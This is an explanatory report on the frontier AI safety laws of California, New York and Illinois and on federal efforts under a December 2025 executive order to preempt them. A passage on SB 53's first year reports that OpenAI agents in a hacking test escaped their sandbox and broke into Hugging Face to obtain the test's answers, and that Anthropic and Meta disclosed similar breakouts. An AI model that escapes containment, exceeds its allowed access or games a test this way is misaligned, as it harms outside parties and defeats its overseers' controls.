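# Whether state frontier AI transparency and incident reporting laws survive federal executive preemption

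## What must frontier AI developers disclose and report under state law?

Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier models, the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California acted first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Each law requires large AI companies to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report certain serious incidents to the state. Congress has passed no comparable law.

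On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. Whether the three state laws survive those challenges, or others, depends a good deal on how much they require and of whom. This section starts with California's law because the other two states largely copied it.

### Which companies and which risks

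The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts companies by computing power and then by revenue. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

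According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, took out models below the computing threshold and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, all to address opposition to the bill. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation the definitions that determine which developers the act covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the Legislature annual recommendations on those definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, and only a new statute can put the recommendations into effect.

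Almost every duty in the act refers to "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, and property damage does not include a fall in a company's share price. The act does not cover a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that harms one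 user at a time.

### What companies must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects listed in the act, including the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). It must also cover the risks of models used only inside the company, including the risk that such a model gets around human oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

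SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the mitigations must be. A company could satisfy the act with a fairly weak framework, as long as it covers the ten subjects and the company follows it. The main constraint is the duty to comply, because a company that violates its own framework violates the law.

The other public document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way for people to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else they did to meet the framework. A company can put all of this in the system card (the technical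 document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model), so companies that already write thorough system cards have little extra work to do.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

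### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. These summaries are not made public. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing. This duty does not itself require a developer to make an assessment, although its framework must describe how it assesses such risks.

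The second is the report of a "critical safety incident". The definition covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

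Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. The theft of a complete frontier model is not in itself a reportable incident if no injury follows. However, the act's whistleblower chapter defines incidents separately, and its definition includes weight theft that leads only to property damage.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*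 page links to the reporting portal, which is open to the public as well as developers. The office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, if one exists, in place of its own.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. Until then, the public learns of an incident only if the company, the victim or an official chooses to talk about it.

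### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter. In court, the employee need only show that the protected report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

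The weakness of the act's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming does not get these stronger protections, but still has recourse under California's general whistleblower statute, which the act leaves intact.

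Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which rise with the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, for which $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Smaller developers that train frontier models must still report incidents, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

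Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's law in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely tracks SB 53 with a few important differences. One is the deadline for reporting an incident, which CIO Dive, citing the governor's December announcement, reported would be 72 hours. Another is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules, which California's agencies mostly lack, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York could therefore clarify or tighten some duties without new legislation.

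Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives the date as 6 July, while Latham & Watkins gives 7 July. The act will require large developers to hire independent auditors, an idea California had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes stronger internal whistleblower reporting and a ban on separate local AI rules.

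| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | In force since 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Close to California's | Close to California's |
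| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Within 72 hours | Required, for the same kinds of incident |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general alone enforces |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

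In early December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, is in effect; the other two state statutes have not yet started. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the three as essentially a national framework for AI safety and transparency, which is a fair description of the laws as written because the biggest developers will probably do business in all three states. Illinois's duties will also take effect in stages, with the framework and audit requirements coming later than the rest, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If a ruling or federal statute removed SB 53 this month, no state frontier law would be in effect for at least a few weeks.

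### SB 53 in its first year

When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers were already publishing frontier frameworks voluntarily, though unevenly. The act requires them to keep publishing the frameworks and to follow them. A company may still weaken or abandon a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain red lines.

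Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a violation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

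A much larger test came in July 2026. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the one service that linked the sandbox to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the hacking test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

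Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the breach against each part of the definition. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could arguably apply. The agents had bypassed restrictions that OpenAI placed on them, but it was unclear whether they had hidden anything from OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. KQED reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the text is narrower. The last element was the hardest to meet, because a breach with limited losses does not easily demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.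 Arnold and Llerena also object, persuasively, that a company may need the results of an investigation to know whether it must report, even though the report is meant to let the state start one.

State officials also judged the hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) reports that those did not trigger the law either. Because New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, the gap will exist in all three states from January unless someone amends the definition or New York finds a way to narrow the gap by rule.

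California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports the claim that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack, and *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the accusation that the company built agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. The complaint concerns how OpenAI ran its systems, so it should not be counted as the first enforcement of SB 53's reporting duty. Any parts of the case that rest on other California law could continue even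 if a court struck down SB 53.

The number of incidents companies have reported under SB 53 is not public, and the first official totals are not due until January. The public record so far consists mainly of events that companies chose to disclose. The Office of Emergency Services may hold important reports that outsiders know nothing about, but it more likely holds almost none, because the law defines incidents narrowly.

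Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI urged California to make its law stricter by requiring stronger cybersecurity throughout development and monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for events such as break-ins to computer systems. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which CalMatters described as reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations would expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI developers, and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom has also signed two related bills, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems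 and the other on a state registry of AI auditors.

The rest are still proposals. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, defends the law's modest design as a way to gather evidence. Under that design, companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks them. The study too calls for California to ensure that the state receives enough information on serious incidents. A stronger California law would answer critics of the present one, but it would be easier to challenge in court as a burden on companies that operate nationwide.

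### How federal law can displace a state law

The legal principle behind most of that conflict is preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land and binds state judges to follow them. Preemption is express when a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating some matter. Without such a provision, preemption can still be implied because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room (field preemption), because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve (both conflict preemption). For instance, a federal statute that barred AI companies from revealing their risk assessments would preempt part of SB 53 through conflict even if it never mentioned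 the states.

Preemption can also be partial. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and that if a court invalidates one provision, the others survive. The December 2025 order did not repeal anything. Schmidt points out in *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* that state AI statutes remain enforceable unless a legislature changes them or a court strikes them down.

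A challenger can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement of a law while the case goes on. To get one in federal court, it must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI sought an injunction on free-speech and other grounds against a different California law, which covers the disclosure of training data. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the trial court refused and the dispute went to a federal appeals court. An injunction does not decide whether a law is valid, but it stops the state from enforcing the blocked provisions against the challenger during the case, which may last for years.

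## What does the December 2025 order do, and how much of it has been carried out?

The December 2025 order, Executive Order 14365, directs the attorney general, the commerce secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against state AI laws within the limits of existing law. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), imposes no duties on states or AI companies.

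The pressure on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 therefore depends on what those officials have done. Four of the instructions had fixed deadlines. The Justice Department met its deadline in January 2026. The Commerce Department missed two deadlines and the FTC missed one, all on 11 March, and the three documents due that day were still outstanding in late June.

### The reasons given for the order

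The opening section of the order says that fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside their borders. The only state law it names is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it says pushes AI models towards false results. The section does not mention SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed ten weeks earlier.

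Most of these complaints apply poorly to the frontier laws. Few start-ups will reach the revenue threshold for SB 53's heavier duties, and three closely similar laws are a small patchwork. SB 53 also regulates what a company publishes about its models, not the models' answers. The complaint that state laws regulate beyond state borders has more force, because a company cannot sensibly write separate safety frameworks for California and Ohio.

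Section 2 then declares a national policy of keeping AI regulation "minimally burdensome", and the rest of the order measures state laws against that policy. The standard is so loose that almost any state AI law could fail it. To get a state law struck down in court, though, the government needs a ground in the Constitution or valid federal law, not just a conflict with the president's policy. Section 3 suggests some grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the attorney general's judgment.

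### The litigation task force

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general set it up on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, in a one-page Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

The memo repeats the order's language and grounds almost word for word. Under the memo, the attorney general or a designee chairs the task force, the associate attorney general is vice chair, and members come from the Justice Department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The memo does not name a target. Under the order, the task force consults White House advisers from time to time about which state laws to challenge in court, and the Commerce Department was to suggest candidates.

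### The Commerce list

Section 4 required the commerce secretary to publish, within 90 days, an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws to refer to the task force. The secretary could also use it to praise state laws that promote innovation. Listing a law would not invalidate it, but several other parts of the order depend on the list.

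At a minimum, the evaluation must cover laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs and laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. All three frontier laws are built on disclosure or reporting duties, but the order covers those duties only where they would be unconstitutional. The word "may" gives Commerce some room to list a law based on a plausible First Amendment argument that no court has accepted.

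Commerce did not publish the list on time. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the evaluation had not appeared and that the department's spokespeople had not responded to a request for comment. The list was still missing two months later, according to a 22 June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. No report of its publication has surfaced since, so in early December 2026 it is very probably still unpublished, nearly nine months late. If so, no published list names SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Commerce may have a draft that names both, since the wording of section 4 almost invites it to.

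### The funding conditions and the FCC

Section 5 gave Commerce the same 90 days to issue a notice about the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which provides federal grants for building broadband networks. The notice would make states with laws on the Commerce list ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It had not appeared by late June either. Even once issued, it would exclude no states until Commerce identified the onerous laws.

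The section also asks every federal agency to assess whether it can attach conditions to its discretionary grants. Under those conditions, a state would have to refrain from enacting a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. This part depends less on Commerce because it covers any law that conflicts with the order's policy, including any that the task force challenges in court. It has no deadline and does not direct agencies to impose the conditions. Whether Congress has given agencies the power to do so is a separate dispute.

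Section 6 is the part of the order aimed most directly at safety reporting. It directs the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. If the FCC had the legal authority, which is doubtful, such a standard could replace SB 53's reports with federal ones, which might be much less detailed. But WLF described the FCC as "in limbo", because the chairman's 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce publishes its list, which it has not done.

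One late Commerce document has held up the referrals to the task force, the broadband condition and the FCC proceeding. The order does not specify what happens if Commerce never publishes the document, and nobody outside the government can force Commerce to, because section 9 creates no right enforceable in court.

### The FTC statement

Section 7 required the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement by 11 March on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The theory is that a state that makes a model give less accurate answers is making the company deceive its customers.

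An FTC spokesman told Axios in April that the statement would "come out very soon", but it had not appeared by 22 June. In July the administration put forward a proposal against state AI laws on ideological grounds, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The proposal mentions Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

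None of this applies strongly to the frontier laws. SB 53 does not require a model to change any answer, truthful or not. It prohibits companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is consistent with the federal ban on deception.

### The proposal to Congress and its carve-outs

Section 8 asked two White House advisers to recommend legislation that would create a uniform federal framework and preempt conflicting state laws. It set no deadline. The White House published the recommendation on 20 March 2026. The four-page document calls on Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

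The order barred this proposal from recommending preemption of otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The list of exemptions ends with "other topics as shall be determined". It does not name frontier safety, catastrophic risk or incident reporting, though the White House could have added them under that last item.

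The carve-outs restrict only what the White House could propose to Congress. They do not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from calling one onerous. A frontier law would gain little from being added to them unless Congress took up the proposal and kept the exceptions.

| Instruction | Deadline | Delivered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: litigation task force (section 3) | 10 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 | Part of a wider task force |
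| Commerce: list of onerous state laws (section 4) | 11 March 2026 | Nothing by 22 June | No sign of publication |
| Commerce: notice on BEAD funds (section 5) | 11 March 2026 | Nothing by 22 June | No published list for it to apply |
| FCC: proceeding on a federal disclosure standard (section 6) | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due | Clock has not started |
| FTC: policy statement (section 7) | 11 March 2026 | Nothing by 22 June | Administration proposal on a similar theme in July |
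| White House: proposal for a federal law (section 8) | None | 20 March 2026 | Up to Congress |

Meanwhile, the White House has called state legislators and tried to change AI bills it disliked in Republican-led states, Axios reported. That kind of pressure has much less effect in California, New York or Illinois. Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act 16 days after the March deadlines passed, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July. By June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against.

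### Colorado

The Justice Department's main court action under the new policy was in a case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued in federal court to block the Colorado AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The act covered AI used in sensitive decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. It required companies that build or use such systems to disclose certain information and guard against discriminatory results. xAI argued that the act violated the Constitution and asked for a preliminary injunction.

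On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case as a party. It argued that Colorado's act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected groups defined by race or sex, but exempted some forms of discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon calling it illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

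The Colorado case was apparently the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. It is less clear whether the new task force ran the case. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, and its complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce, the first ground the order lists. WLF nevertheless counts the case as the task force's first win.

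On the day of the intervention, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it. Because the state had already agreed to the pause, the court's order gives little indication of whether the equal protection argument would have won. Colorado's legislature then removed most of the reason for the dispute. On 14 May it repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to the real-world outcomes of AI systems.

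On 8 October, Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit was continuing despite the repeal, that enforcement was still suspended, and that the state attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October on rules for the replacement law.

The Justice Department was only partly responsible for the result in Colorado. Proskauer notes that efforts to amend and delay the act were already under way when xAI sued. Still, Colorado shows that a state can lose a law without a court ruling against it. California looks much less likely to back down. Its attorney general has sued OpenAI, and Newsom wants to expand incident reporting. The legal argument against Colorado's act also doesn't apply to SB 53, which contains no anti-discrimination duty. In its public statements on Colorado, the department attacked the discrimination rules but not the disclosure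 duties, so it has yet to show a court how it would challenge a law like SB 53.

### Minnesota

The second case concerns a Minnesota law, House File 1606, that bans AI "nudification" tools, which add realistic intimate body parts to a picture of someone. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued the state's attorney general on 27 July, arguing that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful speech. The Justice Department has also filed against the ban, but AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, classifies it as a private challenge and lists xAI as the only plaintiff.

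On 31 July the federal judge denied xAI a temporary restraining order, a short emergency block, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had come to court only three days before it took effect. On 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the same delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He added that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day.

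The state's interest in protecting the public from fake nude images weighed heavily in the Minnesota ruling, and a ban on such images is easier for a judge to sympathise with than a paperwork duty. The ruling's point about delay applies more readily to transparency laws. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and a company that asked in late December for an emergency block on the New York or Illinois law would have waited longer than xAI did. Another judge need not follow the ruling, but the company would have to explain its delay.

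### No federal suit against a frontier law

There is no public sign that the federal government has sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The Justice Department's known filings concern discrimination and sexual images. A private party brought the suit over California's training-data law, which is a separate statute.

One likely reason is that the department has had nobody to join. In Colorado and Minnesota, xAI sued first and the government then backed its suits. No frontier developer is known to have sued over SB 53, and OpenAI wants it made stricter. Without a private plaintiff, the department would have to bring the case alone, and Jung argues in the WLF commentary that it would face greater difficulties than it did in Colorado. He also argues that lawsuits are slow and can remove only one law at a time. The missing Commerce list matters less here, since the order lets the task force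 sue over laws that are not on it.

The federal government also has little to challenge in New York and Illinois until their laws take effect in January. A challenge to either law after that would not be surprising.

### The turn in autumn 2026

In the autumn the administration shifted its attention from state laws towards the dangers of AI. On 29 September, the same day as a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. That order did not change the December instructions.

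Five days later Trump announced a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The policy statement under section 7 was due from the FTC chairman. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), and it has to reconcile what Curi, in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

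The Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It then told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The December order treats state laws that compel reporting as constitutionally suspect, yet the federal government now wants some of the same information, though no statute like SB 53 backs its request. If the 120 days run from mid-October, the Force will report around mid-February 2027, about six weeks after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

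The Justice Department also announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, led by Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, a senior official in the deputy attorney general's office. It will pursue foreign states, criminal gangs and companies that use AI for fraud. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and links it to the White House group, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Under an internal memo of 13 October from Attorney General Todd Blanche, it absorbs the AI Litigation Task Force, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026).

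The task force created solely to challenge state AI laws is now part of a group whose announcement was mostly about crime. The Justice Department has not disclosed the group's staffing or cost, and its lawyers could spend more time on fraud and hacking than on California's AI laws. But the associate attorney general, who would approve any suit against a state, was already vice chair of the task force under the January memo, and now has more resources and no less authority.

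As reported, none of these steps withdrew or replaced the December 2025 order. The naming order dealt with terminology, the Force has to write a report, and Blanche's memo moved the litigation unit without ending its work. The instructions to Commerce, the FCC and the FTC still stand, and the Justice Department could sue California at any time without a new order from the president.

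## Can the president or a federal agency override a state law without Congress?

The president and federal agencies usually cannot override a state law without Congress. The Supremacy Clause does not list executive orders among the laws that override state law. A president can displace a state law only by using a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the executive branch. Federal agencies are more limited, because all their powers come from Congress.

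The December 2025 order is consistent with this, because section 9 of the Federal Register text requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". Several major outlets described the order as stronger than it is. The day after Trump signed it, Mike Masnick complained in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) about headlines announcing that the president had blocked states from passing AI laws.

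### Presidential orders and state law

The leading case on presidential orders is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting production. No statute authorised the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3, and Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's will.

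No statute authorises the president to set aside state AI laws, so the December order has at best the uncertain kind of power, and arguably the weakest kind. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered a seizure power in 1947 and declined to grant it. Congress has also failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, as EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). But judges disagree about how much to infer from a failed bill.

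Medellín v. Texas (2008) is closer to the present dispute because it involved a conflict between a president and a state. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas. The police had never told him that a treaty entitled him to help from Mexico's consulate, and the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and about fifty others. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused because state rules did not allow another appeal, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the treaties behind the international court's ruling were not enforceable in American courts by themselves, and that only Congress could make them so.

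Bush had a stronger case than Trump has. He was trying to honour an obligation the United States had accepted by treaty, whereas the December order rests on a policy of light AI regulation. Bush's memorandum also directly instructed state courts, which the December order does not do.

### The foreign affairs argument

Defenders of a broader presidential power have one good precedent, American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), which involved a California disclosure law. The state required insurers doing business there to disclose details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could pursue unpaid claims. President Bill Clinton had reached an agreement with Germany that set up a compensation fund and sent insurance claims to an international commission that relied on voluntary disclosure. The Supreme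 Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law was preempted because it interfered with the president's foreign policy, even though Congress had not passed a statute overriding it.

The administration could try to argue the same about SB 53. The order describes AI development as a "race with adversaries", and a government lawyer could say that California's paperwork slows American companies in that race or exposes their secrets to rivals.

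The comparison is weak, mainly because Garamendi depended on formal agreements with foreign governments. No president is known to have agreed with another country that American states will leave AI developers alone. In Medellín, Roberts also described Garamendi as one of a narrow set of cases in which presidents settled claims against foreign governments or citizens, a practice that Congress had long accepted. The Court in Garamendi thought California's interest was slight, whereas the state's interest in preventing a mass-casualty event among its residents is much more substantial.

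The first Trump administration made this kind of argument against another California programme. In 2019 the Justice Department sued over the state's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon permit markets, claiming among other things that it intruded on the president's foreign policy. A federal judge in Sacramento ruled for California in 2020. SB 53 involves no agreement with a foreign government and deals only with companies.

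National security concerns add only limited support to the president's case for overriding state law. Truman cited the ongoing Korean War to justify seizing the steel mills, and the Supreme Court still ruled against him. SB 53 also lets companies redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, so a developer that holds classified information can comply with both state and federal law. The president's case could become much stronger if the United States entered a binding agreement with other governments on how to regulate frontier models.

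### What an agency needs before it can preempt

Federal agencies can override state law when Congress has given them the power to regulate the subject. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court held that state law could not make Honda liable for leaving out an airbag, because the Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. A lenient federal rule can therefore override a stricter state one, and an AI company would want a minimal federal disclosure standard to do the same.

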